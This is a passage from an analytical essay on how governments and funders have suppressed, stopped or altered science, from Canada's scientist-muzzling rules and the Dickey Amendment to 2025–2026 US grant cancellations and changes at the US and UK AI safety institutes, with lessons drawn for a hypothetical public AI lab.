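Canada restricted press contact more widely and for longer. In November 2007, under Stephen Harper's Conservative government, Environment Canada began requiring communications staff to coordinate every media interview with its scientists, and several other departments copied the policy. Scientists who had once taken reporters' calls directly now needed approval, which could take days.

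The best numbers come from the scientists' union, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), which hired a polling company to survey its members in June 2013. Of the 15,398 people invited, 4,069 replied. In PIPSC's *The Big Chill* (2013), 90% of respondents said they were not allowed to speak freely and without constraints to the media about their work. That figure got the attention, but it is the least informative, since many employees of private companies would say the same. In addition, 37% said that press staff or managers had stopped them from answering a question within their expertise during the previous five years, and 24% said they had often or sometimes been asked, for non-scientific reasons, to leave out or alter technical information or conclusions in a government document.

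The last question covered requests from businesses, campaigners and other departments as well as from managers and political staff. The figure for managers and political staff alone was 19%. The union also had an interest in the result, and scientists with a grievance were probably more likely to reply. The published margin of error, 1.6 percentage points, doesn't account for that. But even if nobody who ignored the invitation had ever received such a request, the 24% would still represent about 980 people, or 6% of everyone invited. This suggests that most scientists may have worked undisturbed, though 980 is too many to blame on a few bad managers.

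An election ended the policy. The new government declared in November 2015 that federal scientists could speak to the media, withdrew the old communications rules in 2016, and agreed to put a right to speak into the union's contracts. When the union repeated its survey in 2017, 53% of respondents still said they couldn't speak freely, according to PIPSC's *Defrosting Public Science*. The share who had been stopped from answering a question fell from 37% to 20%, but this isn't clear evidence of improvement because the earlier figure covered five years and the later one roughly two. Only 18.5% of members replied in 2017, which further weakens any comparison between the surveys. Several respondents blamed middle managers who preferred the old rules, so caution can evidently persist after the government that encouraged it has left office.

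### Conditions on money

A legislature can also discourage research without instructing any scientist. In the mid-1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, spent about $2.6 million a year on research into firearm injuries. After pressure from the National Rifle Association, Congress passed the Dickey Amendment in 1996, which barred the agency from using federal funds to "advocate or promote gun control", according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Experts welcome new federal funding for gun research* (2020). Congress also took $2.6 million from the agency's budget, the same amount it had been spending on firearm research, and reserved it for other work. *Here Are the Gun Violence Research Projects the CDC Is Funding*, by the gun-control campaign group Giffords, describes the two measures together.

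The amendment did not forbid research. The Republican congressman Andy Harris called it "a guard rail, that's all" at a 2019 congressional hearing, according to AAMC's *House Subcommittee Holds First Gun Injury Prevention Hearing*. On that view, the agency could have studied guns all along if it stayed out of policy. But managers could not know in advance which findings Congress would treat as advocacy, so it was safer to fund something else. Even a neutrally written study showing that a gun in the home raises the risk of death helps one side of the debate.

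Congressional Digest, citing a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, reports that publications on gun violence fell by 64% between 1998 and 2012, and that the number of researchers in the field also fell. For 25 years, one senior researcher quoted in the Harvard article did not recommend the subject to doctoral students. The 64% drop doesn't isolate the amendment's effect, because other funders could have stepped in or withdrawn for their own reasons. Giffords cites a more useful comparison, an estimate that gun violence received less than 2% of the federal research money its death toll would predict.

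In 2018 Congress clarified that the government could study the causes of gun violence. It provided no new money, and the clarification seemed to change little at the agency, according to Good Morning America's *Congress approves unprecedented $25 million*. Work resumed on a larger scale only after Congress approved $25 million in December 2019. That was nearly ten times the 1996 budget reported in AJMC's *Gun Violence Research Receives Federal Funding for First Time in 20 Years*, without adjusting for inflation.

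The ban on advocacy remained in the law, so Harris was right that it could coexist with funded research. But for more than twenty years there was mostly no such research, because Congress had removed the funding and the ban still threatened researchers. A legislature could do the same to a public AI lab with a clause forbidding it to "promote" some viewpoint. Staff would have to guess what the clause covered, and the easiest way to comply would be to train the model to avoid the subject.

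### Dismissal

In July 2019 Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, called deforestation data from the country's National Institute for Space Research (INPE) "a lie". INPE's satellite alerts had shown 88% more clearance in the Amazon in June 2019 than in June 2018. INPE's director, Ricardo Galvão, defended the figures and called the president's attitude cowardly. On 2 August Galvão met the science minister and left his post, about a year before his term was due to end (Associated Press, 2019).

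The 88% figure was open to a fair technical objection. INPE issues the alerts to guide inspectors and never uses them alone to calculate the area lost, as Galvão explained in Scientific American's *Brazil's Sacked Space Director Speaks Out on Attacks on Science*. Bolsonaro instead accused Galvão of serving a foreign-backed organisation.

Galvão's dismissal did not stop INPE from releasing its data. He said the minister had promised at their last meeting not to restrict the institute's figures or pressure it over their release. Physics World's *Outrage as Brazil’s president casts doubt on Amazon deforestation rate* (2019) reports that his provisional successor was an air force officer, but one with a master's degree in remote sensing from INPE. Galvão told Eos that the attacks had "backfired on the government" by drawing the world's attention to the Amazon.

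Two years later, the government published INPE's annual deforestation survey on 18 November 2021, six days after the UN climate talks in Glasgow ended, although the report was dated 27 October, four days before they began. The survey, which is more accurate than the alerts, showed that the Amazon had lost 13,235 square kilometres of forest in the year to July 2021, the most in 15 years. Álvares (2021), in *Sources*, a report for the Associated Press, cited three cabinet ministers who said anonymously that Bolsonaro and colleagues had decided to delay publication. The environment minister denied having seen the figures before the talks. Coelho-Junior, Valdiones and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of transparency and social participation undermine the fight against deforestation*, pointed out that the government had traditionally announced the figure before or during the annual summit.

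Bolsonaro's government removed INPE's director, Galvão, and delayed a result by three weeks, but there is no sign that it changed any figures. INPE had a long series of published figures, and outsiders could compare any new one with satellite images. Few of a language model's judgements are that easy to check. Bolsonaro lost the next election, and in 2023 the new government put Galvão in charge of Brazil's national research council.

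### American agencies since 2025

The second Trump administration has used several of these instruments together. On 23 May 2025 the president signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that requires federal science to be reproducible, transparent, open about uncertainty and subject to unbiased peer review. Some of its complaints about earlier practice have substance. It cites a court ruling against the fisheries agency, which had deliberately assumed the worst case for an endangered whale. It also accuses the CDC of letting a teachers' union edit guidance on reopening schools.

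The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the order. Its *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis* (2025) highlights a clause directing agencies to protect employees who hold dissenting scientific opinions. FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, objected in *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025) to the order's "sweeping narratives and debatable assumptions", including its account of falling trust in scientists.

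Most scientists would accept the principles, but the enforcement rules are harder to accept. Each agency head must choose a "senior appointee", meaning somebody the president appointed or a senior executive from outside the career civil service, to oversee complaints that staff have broken the rules. The appointee runs a process that can correct scientific information, and can refer employees for discipline. The appointee "may consult" officials with scientific expertise but doesn't have to. Nobody else may handle such complaints unless another law provides otherwise.

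In 2008 NASA's inspector general suggested that the structure of the press office was part of the problem, because political appointees were responsible for publicising findings at odds with the administration's policies. The 2025 order creates a similar conflict of interest but gives appointees more power. They can have the science itself corrected, whereas NASA's appointees could hold back or rewrite a news release. How they use this power will depend on who is chosen, and a conscientious appointee could use it to fix real errors.

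The administration has also intervened in the National Climate Assessment, a report on how climate change affects the United States that Congress requires the government to publish. In April 2025 it dismissed the nearly 400 authors working on the sixth edition, many of them university scientists who had volunteered. That summer it took the fifth edition, published in 2023, offline, and the independent site Climate.us put up a copy, according to Climate.us' *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (2026). In July 2026 the administration hired a sceptic of mainstream climate science to run the assessment. Rotter (2026), in *Trump Admin Hires Skeptic to Run National Climate Assessment...Mann Clutches Pearls*, on a blog that shares such doubts, called this kind of scrutiny a "stress test" rather than a threat.

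In late August 2026, the White House science office proposed amending the fifth edition, three years after its publication. The amendment concerns the report's most extreme scenario, RCP8.5, in which greenhouse gases and other human influences add 8.5 watts of heating per square metre by 2100. SEJ's *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (2026) notes that the administration acted after UN scientists said a worst-case scenario was no longer plausible.

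In *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2026), the climate scientist Robert Kopp agreed with part of this, citing projections that give a 0.5% chance of exceeding that level of heating and a middle estimate of 5.1 watts. But the published report already called the scenario "Very High" and a much lower one "Intermediate", so it hadn't presented the extreme as the likely future. Kopp objected mainly to the amendment's further claim that the scenario is not relevant to policy. Engineers, for example, design flood defences for floods they don't expect. Scientists also need extreme scenarios to simulate 4°C of warming and study its effects. Lower emissions could still cause that much warming if the climate proves more sensitive than expected.

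Kopp wanted the sixth assessment's authors to settle the question through peer review, as the law intends, but the government had dismissed them. Their dismissal makes it hard to treat the amendment as an ordinary correction, even where its science is right. Former leaders of the programme defended the original review process in Climate.us' *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (2026). The public had until 9 September to comment.

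Some of the dismissed authors have carried on without the government. In October 2026 they published the first paper in a series for research that would have gone into the sixth assessment, according to SEJ's *After Trump Scraps Key Climate Report, Scientists Plow Ahead Anyway* (2026), which summarises a *Washington Post* article. The research can still be published this way, but it won't have the standing of a report that Congress ordered. The administration has also cancelled university grants and changed the government's own AI institute, though these cases involve different institutions and protections.

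### Stopped, suppressed or altered

Suppression is the best documented of the three effects because the result still exists, so investigators can compare what scientists found with what the public heard and when. NASA's release counts and the date on INPE's report are evidence of this kind. Showing that a government stopped research on a topic is nearly as easy when officials issued an order, as in the Soviet Union. It is harder when they only withdrew money, because nobody can list the studies that researchers would otherwise have done.

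Altered conclusions are much harder to document outside dictatorships. The proposed climate amendment is unusual because the government published it and asked for comments. Most changes happen in drafts, before publication. Even with access to the agency's computers, NASA's investigators couldn't reconstruct how much its press office had edited. One Canadian scientist said in the union's survey that managers gave an instruction about the media orally because the public could have requested a copy of an email. The best evidence that conclusions are altered in a democracy is that 24% of respondents reported being asked to alter or omit information, though the survey didn't establish how many complied.

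The shortage of proven cases is weak evidence that agencies' science is rarely altered. Alteration is also the effect that matters most for an AI lab, since developers often keep post-training closed.

### How often it happens

Every episode described so far is well known because somebody exposed the interference. A list of such cases can't show how common interference is, because it omits both the many agencies that ministers left alone, which historians don't write about, and the interference that nobody exposed. The first omission makes interference look more common than it is and the second makes it look less common, and we can't tell from the cases alone which effect is larger.

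Survey results vary enormously. A NASA audit published in 2008 questioned 287 authors of scientific and technical reports at four of the agency's centres, and none said they had experienced suppression of their research by management or knew anybody who had. If those authors were typical, the true rate is unlikely to be much above 1%. In a later Canadian study, 92% of environmental researchers reported interference with their work or their ability to communicate it, according to The Conversation's *Canadian scientists are still being muzzled and that risks undermining climate policy*. That study counted any form of interference, including from private industry and universities, so the figure doesn't measure government interference alone.

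Much of the gap probably comes from differences in who was surveyed and what they were asked about. The NASA audit covered research on every subject, but not press releases. When the inspector general emailed the whole agency for accounts of suppressed climate science, only 11 people replied, and none had anything relevant. But all 15 press officers whom investigators interviewed about climate news agreed that headquarters had treated it differently from other subjects. An agency can therefore have negligible interference overall even if interference is routine on the one subject that worries its political leaders.

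Resistance also works more often than the famous cases suggest. NASA's headquarters told the press chief at the Goddard Space Flight Center, which oversaw Hansen's institute, to monitor everything Hansen did. The press chief thought this improper, raised it with Hansen's supervisors and wrote an email recording the order. The centre's director backed Hansen's right to discuss climate science in public, and no sustained monitoring followed, although staff reported Hansen's media appearances to headquarters for some months. The two officials who gave the order later said they never received the email, but a forensic search found it on one of their computers.

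Like the Soviet geneticists who moved into physics institutes, Hansen had protectors whom the interfering officials could not easily overrule. But such quiet refusals rarely leave a record, and this one is known only because a larger scandal led to an investigation. Nobody knows how many similar orders managers have ignored or obeyed.

A low average rate of interference in government science would be less reassuring for a public AI lab than for a space agency or a crop institute, which may go years without producing anything that troubles a minister. A general-purpose chatbot answers questions about elections, immigration and the government's own record every day, so much more of the lab's work would involve the kinds of subjects where officials have been most tempted to interfere.

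## Are university labs better protected than government labs?

Officials who dislike a university lab's model can put pressure on the lab mainly by refusing its next grant or cancelling its current one. Academics rely on the courts, tenure, peer review and a choice of funders for protection against politically motivated funding decisions.

A university lab's clearest advantage over a government lab is its access to the courts. In the United States, the First Amendment stops the government from punishing people for what they say. A professor or a private university can sue under it, but a scientist at a federal agency usually can't. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled that the amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, though it left open whether that rule covers teaching and research at state universities.

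Tenure is a permanent post that a university can end only for a serious reason, such as misconduct or a financial emergency. Only about a quarter of American academics have it, and it doesn't protect the rest of a professor's lab. Training a model also takes engineers, doctoral students and junior researchers, whose pay often comes from grants. An official who can't dismiss a professor can therefore still leave the lab without staff by cancelling its grants. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2025), a Northern District of California case about cancelled grants, the judge found it undisputed that the cancellations would probably lead to layoffs, interrupt students' education and damage careers.

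Under peer review, outside specialists assess each application and the agency normally follows their advice, so officials have little room to reward friends. A lab with several funders can also risk offending one of them, at least if the others are large enough. American and Australian governments have recently tested most of these protections.

### The American grant cancellations

In January 2025 President Trump signed several orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. One, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), directed the budget office to "excise references to DEI and DEIA principles, under whatever name they may appear". Another barred using federal money to "promote gender ideology". Much the same wording had discouraged research on guns for two decades.

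Agencies then began cancelling grants they had already awarded. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ended 694 grants worth $1.81 billion in just over a month, according to an analysis summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH grant terminations total $1.81B*. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's academic computer science, cancelled more than 1,500 that spring. By 23 March 2026 its grantees had lost $693 million, according to the *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* from Grant Witness, a project that tracks the cancellations.

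Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* (2025) reports that the NSF cuts fell on research into diversity, environmental justice and misinformation. A lab that studies language models can hardly avoid the subject of misinformation. Researchers allege that agencies chose which grants to cut by searching for words such as "diversity" and "climate change". The government says it ended grants that no longer fitted its priorities. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* describes a cancelled cell biology grant whose text mentioned the "diversity" of certain cells. A careless word search would have flagged that grant, but the agency's actual reason for cancelling it is unclear.

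The cancellation letters explained very little. NSF's form letter said that awards "no longer effectuate the program goals or agency priorities". The National Endowment for the Humanities was franker and said it was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda".

### What the courts restored

In June 2025 a federal judge called the NIH cancellations "void and illegal" and ordered the agency to restore some of the grants (Waldman, 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration's Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*). Two months later the Supreme Court blocked the order to restore them by five votes to four. It held that a researcher who wants a cancelled grant paid is in essence enforcing a contract and must go to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but can rarely order an agency to resume a project.

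Six researchers at the University of California did better by relying on the First Amendment. They sued in June 2025 on behalf of colleagues throughout the university, and within three weeks Judge Rita Lin ordered three agencies to restore their grants. On 26 May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld half of that order. It held that researchers who complained only that form letters had ended their grants without explanation probably had a contract claim and were in the wrong court. It also held that researchers who had lost grants over their perceived views on diversity or environmental justice would probably win, because the agencies had aimed to suppress opinions the government disagreed with.

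The government asked the Supreme Court to overturn this decision. In its petition, *Trump v. Thakur*, the Department of Justice asked whether the First Amendment prevents officials from considering the viewpoints that academic research furthers. The government has a reasonable point, since every funder prefers some ideas to others. A health ministry, for example, may fund research on quitting smoking without funding research on the pleasures of smoking. The appeals court objected to the agencies singling out individual grants for their viewpoint, whatever programme had funded them, rather than to all preferences among ideas. On that reasoning, a government could probably still close a whole programme.

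On 16 November 2026 the justices declined to hear the case, without an opinion or a recorded dissent, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). The ruling therefore stands in the western states, but it concerns a temporary order, and the government could return to the Supreme Court after a final judgment. Daily Bruin's *Supreme Court will not hear Trump administration's appeal regarding UC grant suspension* (2026) put the money involved at $150 million, while CalMatters' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) put it at roughly $1 billion. The larger figure probably includes grants that the same judge restored in later orders.

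A university lab can recover its funding if it can prove that officials cut it because of the lab's views. In this case the president's orders were the proof. A more discreet government would leave less evidence, as NASA's press office did by keeping few records of its editing. If an agency said it was ending a grant for training a language model because "priorities" had changed, the lab would have to find out what officials disliked about the model.

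### Harvard's refusal

In April 2025 the White House sent Harvard a list of demands. They included an outside audit of the university for "viewpoint diversity", and departments that failed would have to hire new staff until they passed. For an AI lab, this would amount to a government choosing who writes the post-training guidelines. Harvard refused, and the administration froze $2.2 billion in grants and $60 million in contracts.

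The government said it acted because Harvard had been slow to deal with antisemitism on campus. In September 2025, Judge Allison Burroughs found that the cuts were illegal retaliation for Harvard's refusal and that the research had little connection to discrimination against Jews, according to Casey and Thanawala (2026) in *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*. She restored more than $2.6 billion in funding.

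The government's appeal reached the First Circuit in Boston on 5 October 2026. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that its lawyer told the judges "there's no First Amendment right to money" and that the case was really about contracts. Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) notes that the government largely dropped its arguments about antisemitism, and that one judge suspected it of avoiding them. If the contract argument succeeded, universities would lose much of their advantage over government labs, because their claims would go to a court that can only award damages years later, too late to keep a research team together.

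Harvard's finances show that a university may recover little of its federal funding even if it wins in court. In the financial year to June 2026, nearly all of which followed the ruling, its spending on federal research awards fell 32%. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard's Federal Research Revenue Fell 20 Percent in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) attributes this to fewer new awards, slower spending on old ones and delays after the cancellations. Some of the fall may reflect a decline in grants to universities generally. But although the judge could order the government to pay for grants it had already made, nobody could order it to approve Harvard's new applications.

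Harvard could afford the fight. It put about $400 million of its own money into research that year, still ended with a surplus of $100 million, and was considering asking donors for $500 million. Few universities have reserves this large, and even Harvard's would fund little frontier AI work. Its research in all subjects cost $1.2 billion for the year, about a fourteenth of what Anthropic earned in one quarter of 2026.

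Many other universities have settled. *Tracking the Trump administration's deals with colleges* (Unglesbee, Spitalniak and Schwartz, 2025) lists the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill as the seventh to make a deal with the administration. After losing about $400 million in grants, Columbia agreed in March 2025 to have a senior official review its Middle East programmes. In July it agreed to pay $221 million, and it then got most of the grants back. Columbia said that it had kept its academic independence, but a department now has a new supervisor because the government disliked its teaching.

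Universities found it easier to resist federal pressure together than individually. In October 2025 the White House offered nine universities favoured access to federal money if they signed a "compact" that covered admissions, campus speech and the treatment of conservative ideas. MIT declined first, and six more followed within two weeks. But three of the seven, Brown, Pennsylvania and Virginia, also made concessions in separate deals with the administration that year, after officials threatened each one individually.

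### Who approves the grants

Refusing a grant is much easier to hide than cancelling one, which is conspicuous and open to a judge's examination. On 7 August 2025 the president signed *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Trump, 2025), an executive order that puts senior officials in charge of reviewing discretionary grants, meaning those an agency may award or refuse as it chooses. They must check that each grant fits the administration's priorities and doesn't promote what the order calls "anti-American values". Future grants must also carry a clause that lets the agency end them "for convenience", without showing that the researcher did anything wrong.

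The officials are "senior appointees". Seger (2025), in *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants*, defines the term much as it is defined in the order that put such people in charge of complaints about government science. Seger, who works for a federation of biological societies, regards the new order as an attempt to subvert peer review. Under the new order, agencies can still use reviewers, but only as advisers, and appointees must not routinely defer to them.

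Trump defended the change by saying that every tax dollar should improve American lives or advance American interests. The democratic case for letting elected officials set priorities is that reviewers answer to nobody outside their field and can be slow to fund people who disagree with them. But a government can set priorities by announcing what a programme is for before anyone applies. An appointee who reviews individual applications also learns who the applicants are and what they are likely to conclude. An applicant who was refused money to train a model would have no cancelled grant to show a court and probably no way to find out why.

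Under a similar arrangement in Australia, the education minister had the final say until 2024 over grants recommended by the Australian Research Council, the main public funder of research outside medicine. In October 2018 a Senate hearing revealed that a former minister, Simon Birmingham, had rejected 11 humanities projects worth A$4.2 million that had passed peer review. The applicants had assumed that the reviewers turned them down. On Christmas Eve 2021 another minister, Stuart Robert, rejected six more projects, including two on China and one on climate protests by school students, because he believed they were poor value for taxpayers and did not serve the national interest.

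The second set of vetoes covered only about 1% of the nearly 600 projects the council had recommended in that round. Even a few vetoes can have a large effect if applicants notice which subjects the minister dislikes.

Parliament changed the law in March 2024, following an independent review. Since that July, a board has approved most of the council's grants, including the kind that the ministers vetoed. A minister can no longer reject a project on literary history as a waste of money. Ministers can still block a grant for reasons of security, defence or international relations, but they must notify Parliament. They also appoint the board's members and still approve some larger programmes, such as those for research centres, which are the most likely source of money for a university that wants to train a large model.

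The 2025 American order gave politicians more say over individual grants, a year after Australia had reduced theirs. Neither country had to change its tenure rules to do this. A later Australian government would need Parliament's approval to restore the general veto, while an American president can withdraw or extend the order by signing another.

### Avoiding trouble

The best study of how researchers respond to such pressure concerns a milder episode. In 2003 the House of Representatives came within two votes of cancelling several NIH grants for research on sexual behaviour, and a campaign group circulated a list of more than 150 scientists whose work it objected to. The NIH defended the grants. The sociologist Joanna Kempner later surveyed 82 of the researchers involved and published the results in *PLoS Medicine* in 2008. About half said they now kept controversial words out of the titles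 and summaries of their applications, and about a quarter had dropped subjects they thought too contentious.

Changing a title does the public little harm and might even protect good research from a hostile reader, but dropping a subject is a real loss, and scientists did so here even after politicians had failed to cut the funding. Kempner's sample was small and relied on self-reports, and scientists who had just come under attack were likely to be more cautious than their colleagues. Even so, the result suggests that counts of cancelled grants miss part of the effect. The 2025 cuts were far larger and went through, so they have probably changed more research plans than the 2003 episode did.

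A university team training a model might leave contested questions about gender or race out of its example answers because its grant is up for renewal.

### Company money

Universities also take money from companies, and it is hard to tell from outside whether that money has influenced a decision. In 2023 Joan Donovan, who had led an online misinformation project at Harvard, alleged that the university had shut it down to please the founder of Facebook, whose foundation had pledged $500 million for a new AI institute there. Harvard denied that donors had interfered and said it closed the project because its rules required a faculty member to lead such work, and Donovan was not on the faculty.

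Medicine has better evidence because thousands of trials ask similar questions and most declare who paid. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers, each of which had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. They expressed the difference as a risk ratio:

risk ratio = share of company-sponsored studies that favour the product / share of other studies that favour it

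Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Sponsored studies' conclusions were also less likely to match their own results.

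This design measures influence more directly than a collection of scandals does, because it includes studies that caused no scandal and compares them with others that lacked the influence. It also doesn't depend on leaked emails or confessions. But it can't fully separate influence from selection. Companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs that already look promising, which would raise the ratio even if every scientist were impartial. They may also choose to test their drugs against weak rival treatments. The sponsored trials did at least as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and better at concealing from patients and doctors who was receiving which treatment. Obvious carelessness therefore doesn't explain the results, and a reader who checked each trial's methods would probably have missed whatever tilted them.

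Nobody has yet done the same for AI, but Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, looked up who had funded 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, the share was 58% (19 of 33).

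There is no sign that companies singled out the ethicists, since 48 of the 83 professors in the same data who worked on any kind of AI had received company money, which is also 58%. The count treats a small prize from ten years ago like a large current grant, and it covers only four elite universities. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the companies meant to influence anyone. They argue that people who depend on an industry come to share its view of which problems matter, and they mention leaked instructions telling Google's scientists to "strike a positive tone". Their data show that the opportunity for influence is common, but don't measure its effect on anyone's findings.

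Counting papers gives a much lower figure than counting people. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that large technology companies funded about 10% of papers at leading AI conferences on average, and that public bodies and non-profits were the main funders. The two results are compatible, since a professor may take company money once and write many papers without it. Both results depend on what researchers disclose. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found industry ties in half of the prominent papers it examined, but only one in five papers had declared any. Only about one in five was likely to have had authors, reviewers and editors who were all independent of industry.

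### Borrowed computers and models

Companies also supply things that money alone can't easily replace. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that working with a company may be the only way to get its data, and that some academics declare such access as a competing interest while others don't. Computing power is the scarcest resource in AI. Nur Ahmed and colleagues calculated in *Science* in 2023 that the models companies built in 2021 were on average 29 times as large as those from universities. Because of this gap, many academics who study advanced models have to study a company's product on the company's terms.

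University labs that rely on a company's model can lose access to it. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model that about a hundred academic papers had used. Researchers complained that nobody would be able to repeat their experiments, and OpenAI kept the model available for research. OpenAI did not appear to be trying to suppress anything. But academics who depend on a company's goodwill have some reason to soften their criticism of it, and readers of their papers won't be able to tell where they have done so.

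A university lab that faces no pressure from ministers or shareholders could still copy a company's values when it trains its own model. If an older model writes the example answers for post-training, the new one learns some of its habits, including what it refuses and how it describes a dispute. The largest companies' terms forbid customers to use answers this way to build a competitor, which pushes universities towards models whose weights are public. Most of those also come from companies, and the strongest are Chinese.

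### Two kinds of funder

Whether a mixture of public and company money protects a lab depends first on how much funding the lab can lose. A lab that could survive losing any one funder can refuse that funder's demands. If losing either would close the lab, a second funder only adds another party it must not offend. In August 2025, the NSF promised $75 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $77 million to a project to build open models for science, led by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI with several universities. Each supplies about half the money, so the project would struggle if it lost either one.

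Toronto's Vector Institute gets about two thirds of its money from governments and a third from industry. Abdalla and Abdalla complain that it has stayed largely quiet about ethical problems that its corporate funders cause, though it employs some of the best-known researchers on fairness. They concede that the funding may not be the reason. If it is, getting most of its money from governments did not give the institute the confidence to criticise the companies that provide the rest.

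Clinical trials suggest that mixing funders dilutes a sponsor's influence. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of trials funded only by companies favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with a company among several funders. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes a similar pattern in experiments on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 with only industry funding reached an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 with mixed funding or none from industry. These numbers are small, and companies may keep full control of the trials they expect to favour their product. But 80% of the clinical trials with mixed funding still favoured the sponsor's product, so a company's involvement may matter even when it shares the funding.

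Having several funders should protect a university lab most when the funders want different things. A ministry and a chipmaker have little reason to protect each other's reputations, so a lab that displeases one may find support from the other. The protection is much weaker where the funders' interests coincide. If a lab is funded by a government and the company that sells AI to its army, both would prefer that the lab's model not dwell on that AI's failures. To be free to discuss those failures, the lab would need enough money of its own to do without both, or another funder with no part in the sale.

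## How have governments pressed public and private AI bodies since 2025?

The administration that cancelled university grants has also made demands of a government AI body and of companies that sell models to the government. Officials complained that AI developers were building their own politics or scruples into technology the government depends on. Unlike the public body, the companies could negotiate, go to court or give up the contract.

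### The American institute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. The institute tested new models and wrote guidelines for making them safe. A consortium that grew to about 280 companies, universities and other organisations advised it on how to measure risks. Congress had never passed a law establishing the institute, so the next president could change it without its approval.

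In February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office, Axios and Bloomberg reported that NIST was about to dismiss up to 500 of its roughly 3,400 staff, targeting those still on probation, usually in their first year. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) pointed out that most employees of NIST's AI Safety Institute were on probation. The institute's director had already announced her departure. The institute survived, but its staff had learned how easily the government could close it.

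In March NIST sent consortium members a new partnership agreement. WIRED compared it with the old one and found that it no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members. The new text asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". It also dropped a passage encouraging work to address discrimination by models based on gender, race, age or wealth.

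"Ideological bias" is much vaguer than discrimination. Suppose a researcher found that a model scored identical job applications lower when the applicant's name sounded foreign. Under the old agreement, researchers were plainly invited to report such findings. Under the new one, the researcher would have to guess whether officials would accept the finding as evidence of bias or consider the study itself ideologically biased.

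In June 2025 the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July the president's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from NIST's guide to managing AI risks. It also recommended that the centre test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party positions, and the centre published such a test of DeepSeek's models that autumn. So the government still wanted its scientists to measure political slant, at least in a rival country's models.

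On 29 May 2026 NIST took the word "safety" out of the consortium's name too. It announced that the group would focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote American AI. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. Some of the earlier work continues. One of the six new task groups will study misinformation and flawed reasoning in language models for intelligence analysts, and NIST is restarting another on chemical and biological security. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that the agency had never published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements. Without those records, outsiders can compare the old and new lists of topics but can't tell how much the members' work has changed.

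Much of this was ordinary democratic control. The Republican platform of 2024, quoted by The National, had promised to repeal Biden's order on AI and to support development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". The government announced the new names openly, and a later government can change them back. The March agreement is a more doubtful case, because most people learned of it from a journalist and the government used it to tell hundreds of outside researchers what to look for. But nobody at NIST could refuse any of these changes, and each took effect without public negotiation or a lawsuit.

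### The British institute

Britain's Labour government made a similar change in February 2025, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to Meyer, the government said explicitly that the institute would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and AI-driven disinformation. The two governments had little else in common politically, so one president's dislike of his predecessor can't fully explain the American case.

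The British institute seems to have kept more freedom than its new remit suggested. In December 2025, its researchers and several university colleagues published a study in *Science* in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The study's subject is close to the one the institute was supposed to have dropped, though the work may have begun under the old remit.

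### How far the comparison carries

Neither institute builds models for the public, so when NIST drops discrimination as a concern, developers lose one outside check, but Claude's and ChatGPT's answers don't change. In a government-run lab, officials could drop it from the model's written specification, and post-training would then change the model's answers to match.

The NIST case is good evidence that officials can redirect a public body that has no statute of its own quickly and with little effort, but weaker evidence that a public lab would resist so little. A lab whose model had millions of users would have many more people watching for changes. Congress might also have fixed its purpose in law. And if the rest of the government relied on the model, the lab might gain powerful protectors, as Soviet nuclear physicists did. But a lab's model would matter far more to officials than a consortium's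 list of topics, so they would have more reason to interfere.

### Rules for suppliers

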